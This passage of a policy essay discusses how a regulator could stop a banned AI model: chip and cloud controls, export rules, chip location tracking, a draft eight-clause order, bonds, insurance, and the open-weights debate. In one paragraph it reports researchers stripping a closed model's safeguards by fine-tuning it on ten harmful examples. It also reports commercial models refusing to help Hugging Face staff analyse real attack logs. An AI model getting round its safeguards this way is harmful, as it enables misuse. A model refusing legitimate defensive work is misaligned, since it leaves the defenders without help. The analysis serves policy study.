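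A good blocking order would therefore identify exact files or sites, expire unless the regulator renewed it, and let anyone affected challenge it within days. The law should also make the regulator compensate businesses it blocks by accident, because a regulator spending public money otherwise has less reason to be careful than a company spending its own. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that companies seeking blocks against sellers of counterfeit goods must normally cover the internet providers' costs, which gives them a reason to request only the blocks they consider worth the money.

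## Can control of computing power keep a banned model from running?

An operator that hides its name or moves abroad still needs hardware to run the model. Large models need specialised chips, most of which are in data centres, so a regulator can act through the companies that sell or rent out the chips. This can limit how many people a banned model serves. It is much less likely to stop a single copy, which needs only a few chips, and it does nothing about small models that run on a personal computer.

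### How many chips M needs

A chip can work quickly only with weights that are in its own memory. M takes up 500 GB, and Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 GB:

500 ÷ 141 ≈ 3.5, so M needs at least four chips

Four chips hold 564 GB, which leaves 64 GB. Some of that has to go on the conversations in progress, because the model stores intermediate results for each one. If a conversation takes 2 GB, the number that M can handle at once is at most:

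Four chips: (564 − 500) ÷ 2 = 32

Eight chips: (1,128 − 500) ÷ 2 = 314

Eight chips fit in one server, which could stand in an office cupboard with enough power and cooling. A service handling a million conversations at once would need more than 3,000 such servers, or about 25,000 chips. It would be very hard to hide.

People can also do without these chips if they accept slower output. The Moonshot model that ran on two desktop computers at about 15 tokens a second could produce 1.3 million tokens a day, which might be plenty for a criminal who leaves it writing code overnight.

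### What a cloud provider can see

Many companies rent chips from cloud providers instead of buying them. A regulator could require the providers to identify their customers, cut off a named model or report large workloads.

A provider that checks identities learns who signs the contract, who pays and how many chips they rent. It may not learn who uses the chips if the customer is a reseller or a front. An independent Firm B would pass the check, since its directors could give their real identities without revealing the model. Companies would lose little privacy because they already give their details for billing, but a journalist or researcher could no longer rent a few chips anonymously.

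A legal or contractual duty to cut off M works well when the provider runs the model itself, as Amazon did with Fable in June, but badly when customers rent bare machines and load their own software. The provider could search their storage for M's files, but it would miss encrypted or fine-tuned copies and would have to go through everyone's private data to find the rest. Some chips also keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, so the provider can't read it. It would be less intrusive to wait for a reason to suspect a particular customer, such as the result of a query test on its public service, and then demand the weights.

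American export rules already contain a condition on model weights. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case for sales of chips such as the H200 to China, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must list intended remote users from China and several other countries. They must also verify restrictions on cloud services, including limits on transfers of model weights. A licence could similarly forbid the buyer to run M, though someone would still have to check that the buyer complied.

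The provider can compile workload reports without opening any files, by measuring how many chips a customer uses, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Training keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while chips that answer users' questions get busier and quieter over the day. The provider could probably tell these two uses apart, but it couldn't tell whether the model answering questions is M or a harmless one of the same size. The reports would also reveal business secrets, such as how fast a start-up is growing.

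Reporting only large workloads would protect small customers, but it would also help Firm B. The chips used for training have to work closely together, whereas each copy of M runs independently, so Firm B could rent eight chips from each of 100 providers and look like a minor customer to all of them. None of these duties affects the bank, which runs M on its own servers.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

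The United States already uses chips to control what foreign companies can do with AI. Its export rules long focused on where chips went and who received them, so Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to prevent this.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns their customers. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, and one that already had them must get a licence within 90 days,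 by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

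990 × 16 = 15,840

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

That is enough for 189 minimal copies of M, or for 94 eight-chip servers handling nearly 30,000 conversations at once. The threshold would obstruct a company that wanted to train a frontier model or serve a whole country, but a criminal group could run M while staying far below it.

The rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. A developer could not easily train one model across separate sites, but could run copies of M on them without difficulty.

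The rule also applies to customers according to where they or their parent companies are based, regardless of which model they run. If Firm B were British and had no Chinese parent, it could rent thousands of chips to run M. To enforce bans on models, a rule would have to require a licence for supplying computing power to customers who run a banned model, or forbid that supply.

The same document removed the export classification for AI model weights, which was part of a January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI that the government never enforced. The United States thus tightened its control of chips but dropped a category that could have covered exports of some models' weights.

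### Chips that went through intermediaries

A control on chips fails if the buyer passes the chips on. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, grew in three years from an inactive gaming subsidiary into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN investigation summarised in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

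Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that American officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024. The officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Officials later inspected the company, and the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation. Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025.

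In December 2026 CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reported an indictment of Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that Shao conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. No court has yet tested that allegation, but there is other evidence that chips get past American restrictions. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, describes purchases of Nvidia chips by Chinese universities that the restrictions were supposed to prevent.

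Even if Megaspeed did nothing wrong, the investigation was slow compared with M, which could reach a new server in seven minutes. At least five months passed between the first suspicion and the end of Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia's refusal to sell more chips did not recover the ones it had already delivered.

Chinese companies may also have bought chips openly through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). In guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that such purchases had always needed a licence. It did not make genuine data-centre operators stop their existing operations if they otherwise followed the rules, presumably because stopping would have disrupted many lawful customers. The November rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the receiving company is American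 and the exporter reports the sale.

### Chips that report where they are

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect when exported chips are diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and location signals from the chips.

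One way to verify a location is to time the chip's reply to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way:

5 × 300 = 1,500 km

The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. The smuggler could try to extract the chip's secret key and let another machine answer, or disconnect the chip, in which case the authorities would know that it was missing but not where it was.

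A location check doesn't show what the chip is running. Companies give up little privacy if the chip reports only a rough position, but they may worry that the same channel could carry other information or let an attacker in.

A stronger feature would make the chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a digital licence. A regulator could then disable Firm B's chips without finding them, but this would stop all the work on those chips, including any for innocent customers. A manufacturer could instead make the chip reject M's exact file, but a lightly fine-tuned copy would still run. Chips that ran only approved models would stop unapproved variants as well, but a government or manufacturer would then decide what every university and company may compute. That seems far too much power to grant to stop a few banned models.

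In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia now plans to require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits.

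Inspection might be the easiest option to introduce, but the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March mentions only "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company could move chips before an announced visit. Rehman also criticises giving the Commerce Secretary up to a year to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply only to chips exported or transferred abroad after that, so many older chips would stay untracked for years.

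On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes. According to Faisal, congressional leaders had already agreed to include them. Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. The House passed a separate remote-access bill in January by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. None of these bills was law as of 4 December. All of them are aimed at China, so they would help against a banned model only if its operator was Chinese or a later law used the same tracking for other purposes.

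### How fast the control weakens

Controls on chips work best when a dangerous ability is expensive to run, but that cost falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a difficult science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents.

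An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. The table applies these rates to a workload that costs $1 million today.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| 10-fold | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 5-fold | $200,000 | $40,000 |

The table assumes that costs keep falling at the same rate and that users can switch to whichever model is cheapest. But Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium at first and then lose it to competition. If so, part of the fall comes from lower profits, and the number of chips needed shrinks more slowly than the price.

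Five years from now, M will still take up 500 GB unless someone compresses it, but newer models will supply the ability that made it dangerous with less computing power, eventually even on a home computer. Some uses may need a lot of computing power for longer because, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, the hardest tasks often require a model to produce very long outputs. A hacking campaign that kept many copies of M busy for days, for example, would still need a lot of chips.

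The time gained depends on how small a workload the authorities can detect. Suppose cloud checks reliably catch anyone who spends more than $50,000 on a banned use. A $1 million workload is 20 times that limit, and the time until it falls below the limit is:

At 13-fold a year: log 20 ÷ log 13 ≈ 1.17 years, or 14 months

At 5-fold a year: log 20 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.86 years, or 22 months

For a model as demanding as M, controlling computing power might therefore prevent large-scale use of the dangerous ability for one to two years. The regulator could extend this period by lowering the limit, but at the faster rate the limit would have to fall from $50,000 to under $4,000 in a year to catch the same activity. By then, the checks would cover a great many students and small businesses.

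## What would an order built to survive copying say, and what would it cost?

An order against M would survive copying best if it applied to Firm A, to M's weights and to anyone who knowingly holds them. Such an order could stop a relaunch under a new name, stop most sales and reach the bank. It would do much less about an anonymous copy. Fines alone would not enforce it, because a company with almost no money has little reason to fear them. Some researchers think any order issued after release comes too late and that governments should control dangerous models earlier. Others expect such controls to do more harm than good.

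### A model order in eight clauses

The draft order below borrows from the orders and bills already described. In the United States it would need a new statute, because an ordinary injunction cannot bind an independent buyer.

1. Model: The order covers M and every model whose weights derive from M's, under any name. The regulator keeps a sealed copy of M for comparison. A holder can get a variant exempted by showing that the dangerous ability is gone.
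2. People: The order binds Firm A, its affiliates, managers and successors, and anyone else who has notice of it and holds or runs a covered model.
3. Freeze: None of them may sell, license, copy or move a covered model, except to hand it to the regulator.
4. List: Within 48 hours, Firm A must swear to a list of every copy it knows of, including backups, and of everyone who has ever received one.
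5. Recipients: Firm A must send the order to everyone on the list. They must stop using M and confirm this in writing. A critical service such as a hospital has up to 30 days to replace M, and researchers may apply to keep an offline copy.
6. Intermediaries: The regulator may serve the order on hosts, cloud providers, app stores and payment firms. It must name the exact files, sites or accounts to cut off.
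7. Inspection: The regulator may search storage, read logs, interview staff and demand the weights of a suspected variant.
8. End and appeal: The regulator must publish its reasons and justify the order to a judge within seven days. Anyone affected can take part or appeal later. The order lapses after 90 days unless the regulator shows that the danger remains.

| Clause | Firm A renames M | Firm B buys the weights | The bank fine-tunes its copy | A copy appears on a public site |
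|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stops it | Covers the model, not the buyer | Covers the variant, not the bank | Covers the copy, not its holders |
| People | Firm A is already bound | Stops it once Firm B has notice | Stops it once the bank has notice | Stops only holders the regulator can identify |
| Freeze | No effect | Stops a later sale | Stops the bank from passing it on | Too late |
| List | No effect | Reveals an earlier sale | Reveals the bank's copy | May help to trace the leak |
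| Recipients | No effect | Gives Firm B notice | Gives the bank notice | No effect |
| Intermediaries | Cuts off a relaunch | Cuts off a public service | No effect | Removes it from the sites served |
| Inspection | Confirms that it is M | Confirms that it is M | Can find the variant | Confirms that it is M |

The end date and the right of appeal are not in the table because neither stops any of the four moves. Both protect people from a bad order, but the end date also gives someone with a hidden copy a date to wait for.

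The list matters most for a sale made before the order. Firm B would have to stop once it received the order, and the regulator can send it the order only after learning that Firm B exists. A manager who left Firm B off the list would commit perjury.

The freeze has to come without warning, because M can reach another server in seven minutes. English courts already work this way when they expect a defendant to hide money. A judge can freeze the defendant's assets after hearing only the applicant, then hear both sides soon after. The applicant normally has to promise to pay for any losses if the freeze proves unjustified.

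None of the eight clauses covers a model that Firm B distilled from M's answers. The regulator would probably need a separate order based on what that model can do.

### Why a huge fine may not deter anyone

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because they cannot lose more than they have.

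Suppose an evader sets up a shell company to run M. The company earns $1 million a day for 100 days and pays the profits to its owners as they come in, keeping only $5 million. The law sets a fine of $20 million a day, and the authorities have a 50% chance of catching the company.

Gain: $1 million × 100 = $100 million

Fine on paper: $20 million × 100 = $2 billion

Expected loss: 0.50 × $5 million = $2.5 million

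Doubling the fine would not change the expected loss. Real companies do arrange their affairs this way. When the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shipping companies and cargo owners quickly began looking for ways to reduce their exposure.

A bond would change the calculation. Suppose that nobody may run a model as capable as M without first depositing $250 million, which the government keeps if the company runs a banned model:

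0.50 × $250 million = $125 million

The expected loss is now larger than the gain. The smallest deposit that would cancel out the gain is $200 million (the $100 million gain ÷ a 0.50 chance of being caught). If the chance of being caught were 20%, the deposit would have to be $500 million, so better detection would make bonds cheaper for honest companies too.

A $250 million bond would still cost each of those companies $12.5 million a year if it could earn five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere. A start-up might not have the money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that asset requirements keep out some people whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best requirement is lower than the full harm they might cause. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting each bond at about twice what the company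 expects to earn from the model before the authorities would notice a violation.

Compulsory insurance needs less money up front. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is only $1,000. Coverage of $500,000 would cost $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. The person has little reason to buy it voluntarily, since most of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

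Insurance suits accidental leaks better than evasion. It improves behaviour only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. Otherwise it can make the customer less careful, and Shavell finds that a simple asset requirement may then work better. An insurer could check whether Firm A encrypts M's weights and limits access to them, but it could not easily tell whether a manager planned to sell a copy in secret. Insurers also generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing.

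Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks only. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a specialised insurer, and none could use a subsidiary to insure only itself. Each developer would then lose money if another was careless. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in such a requirement, although it did not fund the research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours a jointly owned insurer and suggests adding catastrophe bonds, for which investors put up the full sum in advance. The money would be there even if the developer went bankrupt, but investors charge a high price for taking the risk.

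Personal liability does not require a deposit. If the shell's director had $20 million and the law made that available too, the expected loss would rise to:

0.50 × ($5 million + $20 million) = $12.5 million

That is still far less than $100 million. Prison might deter the director more, because the company cannot serve the sentence for them. But prison works only on people whom the police can identify and arrest.

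The bond deals best with deliberate evasion, but it has to be in place before the offence. Firm B will not deposit $250 million if it plans to run M in secret. Somebody would have to refuse it service until it paid the deposit, which amounts to requiring a permit.

### The case for control before release

Because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights, Toh and Jain would keep the most capable models closed and leave less capable ones open. Developers could do this voluntarily, but one company's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally dangerous model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that no common standard prevents this. They want developers to release weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed.

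A government could require a licence before release for models above a certain level of ability, with a bond as one condition. It could also require a staged release, in which trusted users get the model before the public does. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. More users then got access through an online service, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Three of the eight contributors to Tse and colleagues' framework work for Z.ai, so it is not an independent judgement of how well the release went.

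The framework also recommends a lower danger threshold for publishing a model's weights than for offering it online, where filters and monitoring can reduce the danger.

The least restrictive measure would be a register of copies, in which developers would record everyone who received a very capable model's weights. The regulator would then have most of Firm A's list before it needed an order. The register would omit stolen copies, show thieves where to look, and be useless for a model that anyone could download. But for licensed models like the bank's, it would save the most time for the least money.

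### The case against restricting open weights

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights would move risky activity out of sight and leave more power with a few companies and countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. Organisations elsewhere can download a small open-weight model and adapt it on ordinary servers. If they couldn't, they would have to send their data to a foreign provider or go without a model.

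Gomes also argues that restricting open weights leaves the main technical weakness in place. For less than $0.20, researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service. This is a good reason to control fine-tuning services too, but it does not make open and closed models equally risky. OpenAI can find the customer's variant on its servers and switch it off, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy.

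The argument about defenders is harder to answer. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff had to reconstruct what the attacker had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey (2026) recounts in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the staff first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, and no outside company saw the data. GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks. That lack of refusals might lead a regulator to ban the model, but it probably also made the model useful to Hugging Face.

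Model providers could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders access to hosted models with fewer restrictions. But verification takes time, which a company under attack may not have, and some evidence is too sensitive to send to an outside provider. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run locally.

Commey uses a mathematical model to ask whom a restriction delays. If M stays closed, skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each find an equally useful substitute after a random delay. The starting assumption is that attackers do so at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, because attackers are more willing to steal or distil a model. The share still without a substitute after one year would be:

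Skilled attackers: e^(−0.95) ≈ 39%

Ordinary defenders: e^(−0.70) ≈ 50%

Publishing M immediately would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers. But malicious amateurs have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication would help nearly all of them. Commey does not conclude that publication is better. The rates are illustrative, and each of the four policies compared, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

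The model is also useful for planning a staged release. A head start helps defenders only if they install their protection before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Suppose that installing it takes six months on average (a rate of 2 a year) and that defenders get M three months early. The chance that a typical defender finishes in time is:

2 ÷ (2 + 0.95) × (1 − e^(−(2 + 0.95) × 0.25)) ≈ 35%

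Doubling the head start to six months raises the chance to 52%. Halving the average installation time while keeping the head start at three months raises the chance to 57%. A government that delays a release should therefore put at least as much effort into helping defenders use the delay as into extending it.

The case for control before release is strongest when a model would let many amateurs do something that only experts could do before. It is weaker when developers in other countries will soon publish an equivalent model, since an American licence cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing its own. Open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, so a licence would usually delay the spread of a capability by months. That may be long enough to fix known software vulnerabilities, but not to change how a hospital or a water company protects its systems.

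### Approval without published rules

The United States now has something close to approval before release, though no statute requires it. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary system for testing frontier models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after the 12 June order against Anthropic, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such a system is voluntary "in name only", because companies know what happened to Anthropic.

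*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who said the government had begun choosing which companies got early access. But a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

Developers also cannot look up the standard they have to meet. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than a month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still asked which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

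Keeping an AI review framework secret helps the largest companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers had read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small company can't prepare for a test it has never seen. This supports the argument that restriction concentrates power, but the harm comes more from the secrecy than from the testing, and publishing the standard would remove much of it.

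Just Security expects courts to block any mandatory approval system that lacks a basis in statute. An informal system may avoid being blocked because a company that agrees to a request has received no order to challenge. Suing would also risk the company's relationship with the officials who will review its next model.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, draws a different lesson from the June order, which gave Anthropic no due process and rested on powers designed for other purposes. Bullock wants Congress to start writing a proper framework soon, because an agency needs years to build the expertise to run one. That seems right whichever side wins the argument about open weights. Even a government that never restricts a release will sometimes need to stop a model in an emergency, and will do so badly if it has to improvise.

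### What the order would cost other people

Ordinary users are the largest group affected. Fable's shutdown cut off hundreds of millions of people because of what a few might do with it. The definition of the model limits this loss of access, because it lets Firm A relaunch M as soon as it shows that the dangerous ability is gone. The 90-day limit helps if Firm A can't repair M but the danger passes. For a hosted model, the regulator could also accept a reliable filter instead of a change to the weights, as it did with Fable. That exemption should end if anyone takes the weights off Firm A's servers.

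Critical services would get 30 days because some users can't stop at once without putting other people at risk. Airborne Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were allowed to finish their flights when the plane was grounded for a similar reason. A dishonest recipient could use the 30 days to make another copy, so the freeze and the inspectors' right to read logs should apply from the first hour.

A remote off switch in every customer's copy would make the order easier to enforce, but anyone who stole the means of using it could shut down a hospital's system. Commey notes that the US government has already rejected that risk for itself. A June memorandum tells national security agencies to prevent vendors or adversaries from disabling their mission systems without agreement. Hospitals and power companies could reasonably ask for the same protection.

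Researchers may need M to study its weaknesses or to build detectors for its variants. The recipients clause lets them apply to keep an offline copy, but a three-month wait for approval would delay their work too long for it to be useful. A better rule would let a laboratory that already meets a published security standard keep its copy while the regulator considers the application. Each copy adds some risk of theft, so the regulator should probably allow dozens, not thousands.

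The order could also restrict speech. People publish weights partly to share knowledge, and GitHub's removal of Tornado Cash's code showed how easily an order can affect material it was never meant to cover. The draft restricts holding, running and distributing weights, but leaves people free to publish papers about M, criticise the order or report test results. It also requires the regulator to name the exact files an intermediary must remove. The claim that weights are speech seems weaker, because nobody reads them and their main use is to operate a machine, but courts may disagree.

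Even if weights count as speech, a ban is more likely to survive if a court reviews it quickly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system because it did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. The justices required the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case. The draft's seven-day hearing follows that model.

Some orders will be mistaken. The regulator might overestimate what M can do or wrongly decide that another company's model is a variant. Requiring the regulator to compare the weights before banning a suspected variant reduces the second kind of mistake. Both kinds are easier to correct because the order doesn't require Firm A to destroy M, so a wrongly suspended model can be restored. Any compensation for wrongful shutdowns should be capped, because an official who feared a bill for billions of dollars might hesitate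 in a real emergency.

A politically motivated order is harder to guard against, because the official will give a respectable reason for it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and frequent critic of the president, describes a hypothetical administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a new model but not the other's. It also points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, months before the June export order. That does not prove the order was retaliation, and the think tank accepts that another administration might have done the same. But with no published evidence and no hearing, Anthropic had little chance to show that it was retaliation.

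The final clause is the main protection. A judge who sees the test results can ask why the regulator suspended M and left an equally capable rival alone. Anthropic tried to make this comparison in June. The regulator could show the judge details too dangerous to publish, but it should have to publish enough for outside experts to dispute its conclusion. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so the Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override an order. Congress would rarely act within 90 days, but it might well act against an order the regulator kept renewing.
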